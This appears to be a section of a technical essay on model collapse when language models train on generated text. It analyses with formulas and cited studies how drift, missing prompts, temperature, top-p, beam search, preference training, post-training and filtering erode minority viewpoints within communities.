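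Most of these tests count losses over a model's whole output. Seddik and colleagues came closer to measuring loss within contexts. They trained a small GPT-2-style model to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, then compared the next-character probabilities of later generations with those of the first in 300 contexts. The average difference kept growing when the models trained only on generated text, and stayed stable when the training data still included real text. But this result is still an average over contexts, and it concerns text characters rather than viewpoints.

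### How much generated text is too much?

Seddik and colleagues also analyse training sets that combine n generated samples with the same N real samples in every generation. They prove an upper limit on how far the probabilities in a context drift from those of the first model, measured as the sum of the absolute changes:

average change < (1/N) × √(πn/2) × G

G depends on n and on the number of options, which in their case is the vocabulary size. From this they conclude that the amount of generated data should be exponentially smaller than the amount of real data. With a vocabulary of 600 tokens and a million real samples in one context, the formula guarantees an average change below 0.1 only with five or fewer generated samples.

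This is a sufficient condition, so exceeding it doesn't mean that the model will collapse. Much of its strictness also comes from the large vocabulary. When there are only two options, such as documents that express v and documents that don't, G equals 2. The same guarantee then allows about 1,590 generated documents for only 1,000 real ones, with v's share moving by less than five percentage points on average. Under Seddik and colleagues' exact formula, S also stays close to its original value as long as N is large, even when generated samples vastly outnumber real ones. For a question with two sides, a fixed stock of real documents from the community therefore keeps v's share much more stable than the headline conclusion suggests.

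Replacing only part of the corpus slows drift, but Riis's equations show that nothing then makes a share return to its original value. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old data with keeping all of it. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the error on test stories rose. When the output was added to the existing data, the error stayed the same or fell. Dataset size alone didn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large datasets with none of the original stories still got worse, though more slowly.

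Accumulation limits how far the share of v drifts. If the community adds 100 documents per generation and keeps the old ones, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the pool, so an unlucky tenth batch moves the share only a tenth as far as it would on its own. The batches contribute to the variance in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. The final share of v would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points around 70%, and the original real sample alone would give 4.6 points. Without accumulation, the share would end at 0% or 100%.

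Accumulation can't restore a view missing from the first sample, because no later generation will add it. A view with an expected 0.8 copies in that sample has a 45% chance of being absent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also saw some details fade despite accumulation. Their image generators, trained on photographs of faces, kept major differences such as gender but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. In Le's experiment, keeping every earlier corpus necessarily preserved all the rare words in the training text, but the models' perplexity on human text still rose by a factor of 1.3 for Darwin and 1.4 for Melville.

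Another remedy is to train each generation on more generated text than the last. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* treats recursive training as a random walk in which larger samples mean smaller steps. If the estimates are unbiased, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the generation number to limit the total movement. In an example where every estimate errs in the same direction, even quadratic growth isn't enough.

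To preserve a view within a community, the sample of that community's own documents has to grow, and adding documents from elsewhere doesn't help. Quadratic growth would be enough in the unbiased case, but a community that starts with 100 documents would need 250,000 in generation 50. An accumulated pool would contain 5,000 by then.

### Whether fresh data reaches the community

New human writing can also enter in every generation, and here the distinction between the total and the context matters most. In Gilestro's version of the counting model, each generation adds m fresh real samples to n generated ones. Diversity, defined as 1 − S, then settles at a fraction of its real-world level. When m is much smaller than n, this fraction is about

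2m / (2m + 1)

One fresh real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%. The effect depends on the number of real samples rather than their percentage, because the size of the generated sample doesn't appear in the formula. Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb, that one migrant per generation keeps a small population connected to a larger one.

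For a view inside a community, m is the number of fresh documents from that community. If a developer adds 100 fresh documents in proportion to the original corpus, a community with a 1% share contributes about one. Under the standard approximation for drift with migration, the share of v would then average 70%, but it would vary so much that v would be the minority view about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 fresh documents, ten of them from the community, v would be in the minority about 3% of the time.

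Gilestro tested the effect of targeting in a simulation with 1,000 items divided into ten topics. When all the real data went to one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived. When the same amount was spread over all ten topics, only 7% did.

A dissenting view within the community needs more real samples. An item with share p has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 1/p real samples. If 5% of the community's documents express the dissenting view, reaching that chance takes 20 fresh documents from the community or 2,000 from the whole corpus. The view's marginal share of 0.05% also gives 2,000, consistent with the copy-count rule. Collecting directly from the community takes a hundredth as many documents, but it requires knowing that the community exists.

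Le's experiments show that adding fresh text can preserve more rare words than the fresh text itself contains. With 10% fresh text in every generation, the Darwin models' training text kept 49% of its original rare words, although the fresh text alone contained only 15% of them. With 50%, it kept 86%. These are totals for a whole book, so they don't show whether some kinds of passage lost far more than others. Similarly, if a developer reports only the percentage of human text in a corpus, readers can't tell whether the loss was much greater for some communities than for others.

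### One context at a time

Seddik and colleagues define total collapse for a single context chosen in advance. In a footnote, they mention the case in which every context collapses, but they leave it for future work because it would require bounds that hold for all contexts at once.

The gap matters because the average for one context is a poor predictor of the worst case among many. In a single community like the one described above, with 100 documents per generation and a 70/30 split, one view takes over after about 122 generations on average. Among 1,000 such communities drifting independently, the first to lose its majority view would probably do so after about 30 generations. A guarantee for every community would therefore need more documents per community than a guarantee for a typical one.

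Independence between contexts is a strong assumption. A real language model shares its parameters among all contexts, so an error in one may affect another, and documents from similar communities may help keep a view from disappearing. Population geneticists have models of partly connected groups, but the bounds for a single context don't include such connections. The bounds also assume that the community receives exactly n documents in every generation, which is true only if someone prompts for it that often.

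## What happens when the context itself is generated

Whether a community stays in the training data depends on how the contexts are chosen. In one kind of recursive training, people or a fixed list supply the prompts, and the model writes only what follows. If five prompts on the list point to a Baptist discussion board, the model writes five Baptist posts in every generation. In the other kind, the model writes whole documents without a prompt, so it samples the contexts too. The first few words may turn a document into a Baptist post, a recipe or a football report, and the rest follows from them. The community's share of the next corpus then varies by chance and can fall to zero.

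### Five documents guaranteed, or five on average

In a corpus of 500 documents, a community with a 1% share contributes five. As before, 70% of its writing expresses view v. (The comparison leaves out the few documents elsewhere that also express v.)

With a fixed list of prompts, the community gets exactly five documents, and the chance that none of them expresses v is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Without prompts, each of the 500 documents has a 0.7% chance (1% × 70%) of coming from the community and expressing v. The chance that none does is 0.993⁵⁰⁰, or about 3%, roughly twelve times the chance with fixed prompts.

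The community averages five documents either way. The extra risk comes from generations in which it gets fewer by chance. It gets none about 0.7% of the time, and generations with two or fewer account for about four fifths of the 3%.

If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the risks grow as follows:

| Chance that v has disappeared from the community's documents | Prompts guarantee five documents | The number of documents varies |
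|---|---|---|
| After one generation | 0.24% | 3% |
| After ten generations | 24% | 55% |
| Eventually | 30% | 99.3% |

With prompts, the eventual risk of losing v is 30%, the same as for drift inside a single community. Without them, the community's share of the corpus also drifts. That share starts at 1%, so it eventually falls to zero in 99% of runs, and v disappears with it.

A larger corpus closes this gap only at first. In 10,000 documents the community has about 100, and the risk after one generation is negligible in both loops. But without prompts, the community's count changes by about ten in a typical generation, and nothing brings it back to 100. The eventual risks are therefore the same as in the table, but they take much longer to appear.

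A fixed list protects only the contexts on it. If developers copied their prompts from users, and the community's members rarely used the model, the list might give the community no guarantee. Generated text on the web probably falls between the two loops, because people write most of the prompts but nobody keeps the proportions of different prompts constant.

### Falling back on a more general context

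A model that has lost a community's viewpoint can still answer a prompt that refers to that community. Riis shows where such an answer comes from in a trigram model, which is simple enough to inspect. After "Sherlock Holmes", the model picks the next word from those that followed this pair in the training text. If the pair never occurred, it picks from the words that followed "Holmes", and if "Holmes" never occurred either, it uses overall word frequencies. Falling back on a shorter or more general context is called back-off.

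Specific contexts tend to disappear before the words they contain. A three-word sequence survives only if all three words survive and the model writes them in the same order again. Riis ran the loop for 12 generations on the works of three authors, replacing the whole text each time. The Conan Doyle text kept 47% of its distinct words but only 21% of its distinct three-word sequences. Jane Austen's kept 45% and 17%, and Charles Darwin's kept 41% and about 17%. When Riis replaced only a quarter of the Doyle text in each generation, the text kept 86% of its distinct words and 72% of its distinct three-word sequences.

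In a separate run on Doyle's fiction, Riis tracked how often the model backed off to shorter contexts. The run lasted ten generations of 120,000 words each, with five repetitions. After every generation, the model wrote 1,000 test passages of 100 words. Rare two-word contexts vanished, so the model backed off more often and its prose became more generic. Doyle's collected fiction has about four million words, so a 120,000-word sample is bound to miss many rare contexts at the first step. Riis describes the run as an illustration of the theory rather than a confirmation.

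Back-off keeps the text fluent, which makes the loss hard to notice. Suppose a model has lost the Baptist board as a separate context and falls back on discussion boards in general, where v is as rare as in the whole corpus. A prompt that points to the Baptist board would still produce a plausible post, but the chance that it expresses v would drop from 70% to 0.8%. This is blending, caused here by the loss of a context rather than a change of opinion within it.

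Riis does not claim that modern language models work like this. They generalise from similar contexts instead of falling back on an explicit list of shorter ones, which might reduce the loss. If the Baptist board disappeared but a Baptist newsletter survived, a large model could presumably use the newsletter to answer, whereas a trigram model would need an exact match.

### What can hold a mixture of contexts in place

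Keeping part of the old text slows drift, but Riis proves that it does not change the chance that a group of words eventually disappears. If the model rewrites only a quarter of the corpus each generation, a word that occurs once has a 19% chance of disappearing in one generation, compared with 37% if the model rewrites everything.

Riis also works out what happens when the samples are infinitely large, so that nothing disappears by chance. Many different corpora then reproduce themselves exactly, namely those in which every context occurs as often at the end of a sequence as at the beginning. All such corpora are mixtures of endlessly repeating patterns.

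In one simple case, the only symbols are 0 and 1, and each symbol always follows itself. Each text therefore repeats its first symbol throughout. Any mixture of the two kinds of text is stable, whether 50% or 1% of the texts are all zeros, because the shares depend only on how the texts begin. The two kinds are like communities with no vocabulary in common. A perfect learner would preserve their shares, but if a finite sample changed them, the new mixture would be just as stable.

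The result is stricter for models that always write the most likely next word. Two patterns can then coexist only if they share no context, because in a shared context the model writes the more common continuation and drops the other. A bare prompt is a context that all communities share, so by this reasoning a local majority view would never appear in answers to a bare prompt, although it could survive in texts that begin with the community's own words.

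Riis then adds selection, meaning that people or programs choose which generated texts to publish. Some simulated writers look several words ahead before choosing the next one. If they publish without any quality standard, the corpus settles into a state where looking ahead no longer helps, because all patterns longer than the model's basic window have disappeared. For example, a text that repeats 0, 0, 1 is perfectly predictable from the previous two symbols. A model that uses only the previous one can't distinguish the first 0 from the second, so a third of the three-symbol sequences it writes never occur in the original.

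If the writers instead apply a standard that requires longer patterns, such patterns can persist. Riis compared generations with and without such a standard, over 40 generations and with an alphabet of five symbols. Riis measured how many extra bits it takes to encode a five-symbol block with a model that sees only three symbols at a time. The number fell almost to zero without a standard but settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64, with one. However, in the run with a standard, 80% of every new corpus came from a fixed target distribution, so the longer patterns persisted largely because Riis added them back in every generation.

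For viewpoints, the relevant long pattern links an early sign of the community to an opinion several paragraphs later. A standard that checked for this link could preserve it, but one that checked only for fluency might not. In the Doyle run, Riis also tried a filter that favoured words from which the model could continue for five more steps without back-off. It kept the model in familiar two-word contexts for longer, but the text became more repetitive.

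### Which loop the experiments ran

The language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues used fixed contexts. They fine-tuned OPT-125m on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then predicted the 64 tokens following each block, and these predictions became the training data for the next model. The prompts always came from the original articles, so every passage received one continuation per generation. A model without errors would have reproduced the original data.

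The researchers generated text with five-way beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so drift alone can't explain their results. The first model, trained on the real articles, had a perplexity of 34 on real test text. Training on generated text raised this by 20 to 28 points over the generations. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each training set, performance fell only slightly.

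In one of their examples, every generation of the model received the same real prompt about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued with church architecture, the model of generation five with a long list of languages, and the model of generation nine with jackrabbits whose tails come in various colours. A fixed prompt therefore determines only where a text starts. If a model strays from the community's subject after a sentence or two, the community's share of the generated text shrinks even though its share of the prompts stays the same.

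Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, fixed the contexts even more strictly. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 on four sets of images, including Pokémon characters and photographs of faces, each paired with a written description. They then used the model to generate one new image for every description, and trained the next model on these images with the same descriptions. They started each generation from the original pretrained model.

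The images still collapsed. They began to deteriorate in the third generation and became unrecognisable two or three generations later. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover, dropped significantly in every experiment. Yoon and colleagues also varied eleven other factors, such as the length of the descriptions and the number of images per description. Deterioration occurred in every setting, even when 90% of the images were real.

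The guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows its description, had the strongest influence. High settings produced oversaturated images with repetitive patterns, and low settings produced blurred ones. The best setting was about 2.5 for the Pokémon images and 1.5 for the photographs, both well below the common choice of 7.5. Following the prompt more closely therefore didn't protect the variety of the images, and beyond a moderate level it sped up the collapse. These results may not carry over from images to opinions, and none of these measures shows which kinds of image disappeared for a given description.

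Both experiments show that a fixed set of prompts doesn't prevent collapse. They don't show how much worse it would be without one.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions, with the same number for each. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest, so about half of each text was human. In few-shot generation, the model received the name of a profession and three human biographies as examples, and wrote a new one. Both methods kept the professions' shares constant. The seeds fixed more of the context, because the opening of a biography often reveals the person's gender through a name or pronoun. In few-shot generation, the model's output determined the gender.

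The researchers ran each method in two ways. In the recursive version, they kept training the same model on its latest output. In the iterative version, they went back to the same starting model before each round of training. They then asked the models to pick the right profession for human-written biographies from two options, and compared the accuracy for men and women in each profession. The table gives the typical difference across professions, in percentage points:

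| | Human data only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, seeded | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Recursive, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Iterative, seeded | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew under both methods, and the human openings did not prevent it. In the recursive seeded version, the model was 9 points less accurate for male nurses than for female nurses at the start, and 43 points less accurate after five rounds. Men are a minority in that profession, so this resembles the loss of a dissenting view inside a community whose share stays the same. The gaps for other professions changed much less or fluctuated. For pastors, the gap went from 44 points in favour of men to 42.

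Only the recursive few-shot version appeared to recover, and this was probably not a real improvement. By the fifth round, that model's accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 24.6%, about as well as guessing.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The iterative seeded version supports this best, since the gap reached 17.5 points after one round while the MMLU score was unchanged at about 42%. Their other argument, that perplexity improved while bias grew, is weaker because they measured perplexity on each round's own training data. The improvement shows only that the generated text became easier to predict.

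The experiment doesn't show which loop is safer. The seeded texts contained much more human writing as well as more context, and the figures vary too much to rank the methods. The test also measures how well a model classifies human biographies, not how many of the generated biographies describe women.

The clearest example of a loop without prompts is an experiment by Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*. They trained a small GPT-style model from scratch on 10,000 logical expressions, such as "not (True and False)", which a computer can check. The model then generated 10,000 new expressions, which replaced the training data. The number of different expressions held steady for about ten generations, then fell to roughly 400 by generation 15 and to fewer than ten by generation 21. By generation 39, the model generated only one expression.

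They also started five runs with an equal mix of expressions that evaluate to True and expressions that evaluate to False. Within ten generations, one run had moved quickly to only True expressions and another quickly to only False. A third was moving slowly toward True, and two still had equal shares. Nothing fixed the shares of the two kinds, so they changed differently in different runs.

Drift is far too weak to explain this. With 10,000 samples per generation and a 50% share, chance alone would typically move the share by only about 1.6 percentage points in ten generations. Something else must have pushed the shares apart. Perhaps later generations amplified small training errors, or the sampling temperature of 0.8 had an effect, since it makes likely outputs even more likely. Whatever the cause, the shares of contexts in a real loop could change much faster than the 500-document example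 suggests.

### Text published without its prompt

A community's context can also disappear when people publish generated text. Someone might ask a model to explain infant baptism from a Baptist perspective and then post only the answer. The next model learns from the answer without the request. None of the experiments above tests this effect directly, so what follows is reasoning.

Suppose that a community contributes 100 of 10,000 documents, and that half of those 100 are generated answers with no sign of their origin. A model can then recognise only 50 documents as the community's, 35 of which express v. The other 35 community documents that express v look like general writing, and they raise the share of v in the general pool from 0.1% to about 0.45%. The marginal share of v is still 0.8%, and 70% of the recognisable documents still express it. But there are half as many recognisable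 documents, so v has fewer copies among them and is more likely to be lost from them through drift. Knowing the context now removes about 32% of the uncertainty about whether a document expresses v, compared with 70% before.

Missing prompts might therefore help v a little outside its community while weakening the link between v and that community. The opposite mismatch, in which a reply gains a context that the prompt lacked, would do more damage. For example, a member of the Baptist board might ask the model a question without giving any context, then post the model's general opinion on the board. Suppose such replies make up 20% of the board's posts in each generation, and the other 80% repeat the views of the previous generation. The share of v on the board would then fall from 70% to 56% after one generation, 45% after two and 23% after five. This decline would not depend on chance losses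 in sampling, and it could happen without any drop in the number of posts.

One of Riis's theorems supports the first step of this argument. A model trained to predict the next word learns the probabilities of the published text, as far as its design allows. If the prompt isn't in that text, the model can't learn what depended on it. Riis also trained a trigram model and a small neural network on the same generated texts, and both moved toward the same probabilities. The Wikipedia experiment is also consistent with this argument. Its models were trained on the predicted blocks, apparently without the real passages that had prompted them, and the later models' output strayed from the subject. But beam search could also have caused that.

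The problem may also be smaller than it looks, because generated text often contains clues to its context. Proskurina and colleagues compared their seeded biographies with the human continuations of the same openings. At most temperatures, the generated continuations stayed closer in meaning to the opening than the human ones did. An answer written from a Baptist perspective will often mention Baptists, or at least use their vocabulary, and the next model can learn the connection from that. The image experiment also shows that collapse can happen even when every prompt stays attached, so missing prompts can't be its only cause.

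A direct test would train two chains of models on text generated from the same prompts, one with the prompts attached and one without. If missing prompts matter, the share of v in answers to the community's own prompts should fall faster in the chain trained without prompts. The effect should be largest for short answers, which contain the fewest clues about where they came from.

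## Decoding, preference training and filtering

Drift changes a view's share at random but leaves its expected share the same. Decoding settings, preference training and filtering shift the share in a consistent direction. Decoding settings control how a program draws text from the model's probabilities. Preference training moves the model toward answers that people rate highly, and filtering discards some generated text before the next model learns from it. A larger sample reduces drift but not these consistent shifts.

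Decoding and preference training act on the probability of an answer given its prompt. The same setting can therefore make a view more common in answers to prompts that identify its community, and almost remove it from answers to prompts without that context.

### Temperature at the level of views

Before drawing each token, the program can raise every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

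new p(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T), summed over all tokens j

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, which is a form of sharpening. Near 0, the program almost always picks the most likely token.

Suppose that a single token decides which view a text expresses, such as "wrong" or "right" after "Baptising infants is". The formula then applies directly to the views' shares. A temperature of 0.8 raises each share to the power 1.25 before rescaling. In the Baptist community, where v has a share of 70%, 0.7 becomes 0.640 and 0.3 becomes 0.222. After rescaling, v has about 74% and the dissenters fall from 30% to 26%. Under a bare prompt, v falls from 0.8% to 0.24%, losing about 70% of its share in one step.

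If each model trains only on its predecessor's answers and learns their shares exactly, the effect compounds:

| Generation | v in its community | Dissenters in the community | v under a bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 74% | 26% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | 0.008% |
| 5 | 93% | 7% | 0.00004% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.04% | practically 0 |

With 100 community documents per generation, drift alone would take about 122 generations on average to eliminate all but one view. At a temperature of 0.8, the expected number of dissenting documents falls below one by the eighth generation. Because the local majority's share keeps rising, chance is much less likely to eliminate it.

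The effect on v's marginal share depends on where the contexts come from. If a fixed list of prompts keeps the community at 1% of the corpus, v's marginal share falls only from 0.80% to 0.76% in the first generation. If the model writes without prompts, temperature also affects the opening words, which determine the community. If the only alternative to the community is one large remainder, the community's share falls from 1% to 0.32%. But if the corpus consists of 100 communities of equal size, each stays at 1%. Temperature reduces an option's share when it is less common than the alternatives at the same point in the text, so a low share alone doesn't lead to a decline.

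Sampling at a temperature below 1 also amplifies chance movements. Briesch and colleagues sampled their logical expressions at a temperature of 0.8. If temperature acted on True and False expressions as it does on v, it would raise the typical movement over ten generations from 1.6 to about 6 percentage points, still too little to explain the runs that ended up with only one kind of expression.

### Top-p sampling and beam search

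Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether. The program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and draws one token.

With p = 0.95 and a single deciding token, v disappears from answers to the bare prompt immediately, because the opposing view's 99.2% share exceeds p by itself. In the community, v has only 70%, so top-p keeps both views and their shares don't change. A dissenting view with a 4% share would disappear there too. Top-p therefore works like a threshold, and the next model gets no examples of a view that falls below it.

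Programs often apply temperature before top-p. In that order, the dissenting view held by 30% of the community would disappear in the sixth generation at a temperature of 0.8, or in the third at 0.6.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token in every likely way, and keeps only the most probable results. At the end it returns the most probable finished text it has found. If v and its rival use equally varied wording, beam search always returns v on the Baptist board and never in answer to a bare prompt. The dissenters disappear in one generation. (Riis's result that patterns sharing a context can't coexist under most-likely-word generation describes a similar outcome.)

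All three methods work on tokens or texts, and none identifies views. A rare view can survive top-p sampling if the answers expressing it begin with common words. For example, 10% of answers might open with "Historically", and 8% of those might go on to express v. The view's share is again 0.8%, but neither step falls into the bottom 5%, so top-p can keep it.

Sharpening can even favour a minority view. Suppose that 40% of a community's posts express one view and all begin with the same word, while the other 60% are split evenly among three opening words, at 20% each. At a temperature of 0.8, the minority view rises from 40% to 44%. Always picking the most likely first word would make every generated post express the minority view. The percentages in the table are therefore exact only when the views separate at a single token.

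### How preference training changes the answers to a prompt

In a common form of preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to estimate a reward r(x, y), a score for answer y to prompt x. They then train the model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this step. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give the best possible result of this training as

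π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. If all texts expressing the same view receive the same reward, training multiplies the odds between two views by a fixed factor. When the reward for the more popular view is higher by β, that factor is about 2.7, and the dissenters' share of the community falls from 30% to 14%. If β is ten times smaller, the same difference in reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so even a slight preference can leave only one answer.

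More preference data makes the reward estimate more accurate but doesn't remove this effect. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work in which common combinations of reward and penalty favour a single type of answer even at the optimum.

Low temperature tends to favour whichever view is already ahead in a context, but preference training can work against a local majority. If most of the people comparing answers come from outside the Baptist community, they may prefer the mainstream view even when the prompt clearly comes from a Baptist board. With a difference in reward equal to β, the share of v in its own community would fall from 70% to 46%. Repeating the step in the next two generations would reduce it to 24% and then 10%. These figures are derived from the formula, not from an experiment, but they show that a clear context protects v only if the reward depends on that context.

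Combining many people's judgements into one score can cause this problem. Skobelev and colleagues summarise work in which the combined score behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how many alternatives voters place below it. With only two answers, the one most annotators prefer wins, and few annotators come from a small community.

### Where post-training loses variety

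Preference training is usually only one part of post-training, the set of steps that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each step. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models with about 7 billion parameters whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The 13 models they compared include one base model and three lines of development from it:

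- Think learns to reason at length before answering. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They finished with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.
- Instruct answers directly. It starts from the fine-tuned version of Think and goes through the same three types of training, but its fine-tuning examples come from more sources.
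- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning to the base model and skips the other two steps. It has six versions.

For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. On average across 15 tasks, fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's semantic variety in the Think line, and DPO removed another 4%. In the Instruct line, they removed 38% and 23%. The final models retained 38% and 34%, compared with 93% for RL-Zero.

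The most relevant prompts come from PRISM, a dataset about people's differing values and preferences, which the researchers used to test for a single perspective on contested topics. They applied four measures to 500 prompts:

| Model | Semantic variety | Effective number of different answers | Variety of wording | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.408 | 4.6 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 0.100 | 1.7 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
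| Think, after DPO | 0.089 | 1.6 | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Think, final | 0.091 | 1.6 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 0.141 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.096 | 1.7 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Instruct, final | 0.090 | 1.6 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 0.367–0.400 | 4.2–4.6 | 0.35–0.44 | 1.06–1.09 |

Semantic variety is the average distance between the embeddings of two answers. The effective number is the Vendi score, which is at most 16 here. Variety of wording is the number of distinct runs of words, corrected for length. The contradiction score is near 0 if the answers imply each other, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if they contradict each other more than they agree.

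Both final models lost about 78% of the base model's semantic variety on these prompts, while their variety of wording roughly tripled. A user who asked the same question several times would see different wording and probably much the same content.

It is less clear how many viewpoints disappeared. Think's contradiction score stayed above 1, which could mean the model still gave opposing answers or was incoherent. Instruct's score fell below 1, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a narrowing of positions as well as form. They say their measures can't identify which perspectives a model has lost. Some of the base model's variety may also come from off-topic responses, since it wasn't trained to answer questions. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety consisted of errors, but answers to contested questions can't be checked in the same way.

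The largest loss of variety in the Think line came before any preference training, after fine-tuning on text from two other models. That fine-tuning is itself a step of recursive training. Training Instruct on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety across all tasks, but only about 13% on PRISM. Since Instruct started from a model that had already narrowed, this doesn't show what training on broad data from the beginning would have done.

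Making Think answer without reasoning first didn't restore variety either, as the PRISM figure rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss lies in the trained model and that changes at the time of use alone cannot fix it. RL-Zero kept its variety but performed much worse on other tasks. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93% and Instruct 80%.

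Further training on survey answers can restore variety. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistant models on answers to three large opinion surveys, including the General Social Survey in the United States. They measured the probability that two of a model's answers to the same question match, and divided it by the same probability for real respondents. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough survey data all four came close to 1.

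The same study shows why fine-tuning doesn't inherently make a model's output more or less varied. In its theory, a model trained on limited data can be either too uniform or too varied, and this error must disappear as the model's predictions approach the true distribution. But a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that each view has the right share, because the matching probability, like entropy, stays the same if two views swap shares.

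### Typicality bias and verbalized sampling

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that sharpening can start with annotators' preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They draw on established findings in cognitive psychology that people tend to prefer familiar text, and report finding the bias in preference datasets. If annotators reward familiarity as well as quality, a model learns to give typical answers even when unusual ones are just as good. According to the summary by Skobelev and colleagues, annotators favoured answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the answers were matched for correctness.

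The formula for preference training shows how such a bias would act. Suppose that the reward includes the logarithm of an answer's probability under the reference model, multiplied by a weight α. The result becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

When answers are equally good, this is the same as lowering the temperature. If α is a quarter of β, the power is 1.25, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.8. The earlier table then applies to views, with the same caveat about wording. However, the probability the base model assigns to an answer depends on the prompt, while an annotator's sense of what is typical may not. A Baptist post against infant baptism is typical of its board but could seem unfamiliar to an outsider.

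Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, since the Think models lost most of their variety before preference training began. It fits better with the loss of variety in the Instruct models during DPO, although the Olmo study didn't test for this bias.

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training, in which the user asks the model for several answers and their probabilities. VentureBeat gives a version of the instruction: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." Zhang and colleagues report that this increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with direct prompting, without making answers less accurate or less safe.

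Much of that gain may come from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling performs similarly to or worse than a prompt that simply requests all possible answers. On one set of simple questions with up to 50 answers each, the plain request scored 89.8% for coverage with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and verbalized sampling scored 84.3%. With a small Llama model, verbalized sampling scored slightly higher, at 89.8% compared with 88.6%.

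Even perfect verbalized sampling would have limited value for a rare view. If it recovered the original distribution exactly, five answers to a bare prompt would include v only about 4% of the time, while five answers to a prompt from the community would include a dissenting answer 83% of the time. The method could therefore help dissenters inside a recognised context much more than it helps v outside one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method, Spectrum Tuning, that trains on diverse valid outputs.

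### Filtering against a small reference

Developers often filter generated text to keep errors and nonsense out of the next training set. A common standard for good text is similarity to a collection of real examples. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* examines this kind of filtering when the collection is small and one-sided, as it may be for a hospital or bank that can't share data.

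The theoretical part uses a bell curve in place of a real model. In every generation, the model produces many candidates, a filter keeps the fraction closest to a target, and these are added to all the earlier data. Accumulating data keeps the variance from collapsing when there is no filter, but with the filter, the average moves toward the target and the variance shrinks to zero. The variance declines as a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly, but it never stops declining.

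A simple calculation shows the same pattern for views. Suppose that the Baptist community filters generated posts by their similarity to its archive, and that a post expressing v is twice as likely to pass as a dissenting one. If each generation replaces the last, the share of dissenting posts falls from 30% to 18%, 10% and then 5%, and reaches 0.04% after ten generations. If the community keeps all its old posts and adds an equal batch each time, dissenting posts still make up about 12% of the pool after ten generations. Keeping old data slows the loss considerably but, unlike with drift, doesn't stabilise the shares.

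In the main experiments, the researchers trained an image generator on the full data, then divided the real images among ten holders as references for filtering. In each round, a filter selected a quarter of the generated images. When the reference contained only airplanes, one of the ten image classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the training set quickly lost variety.

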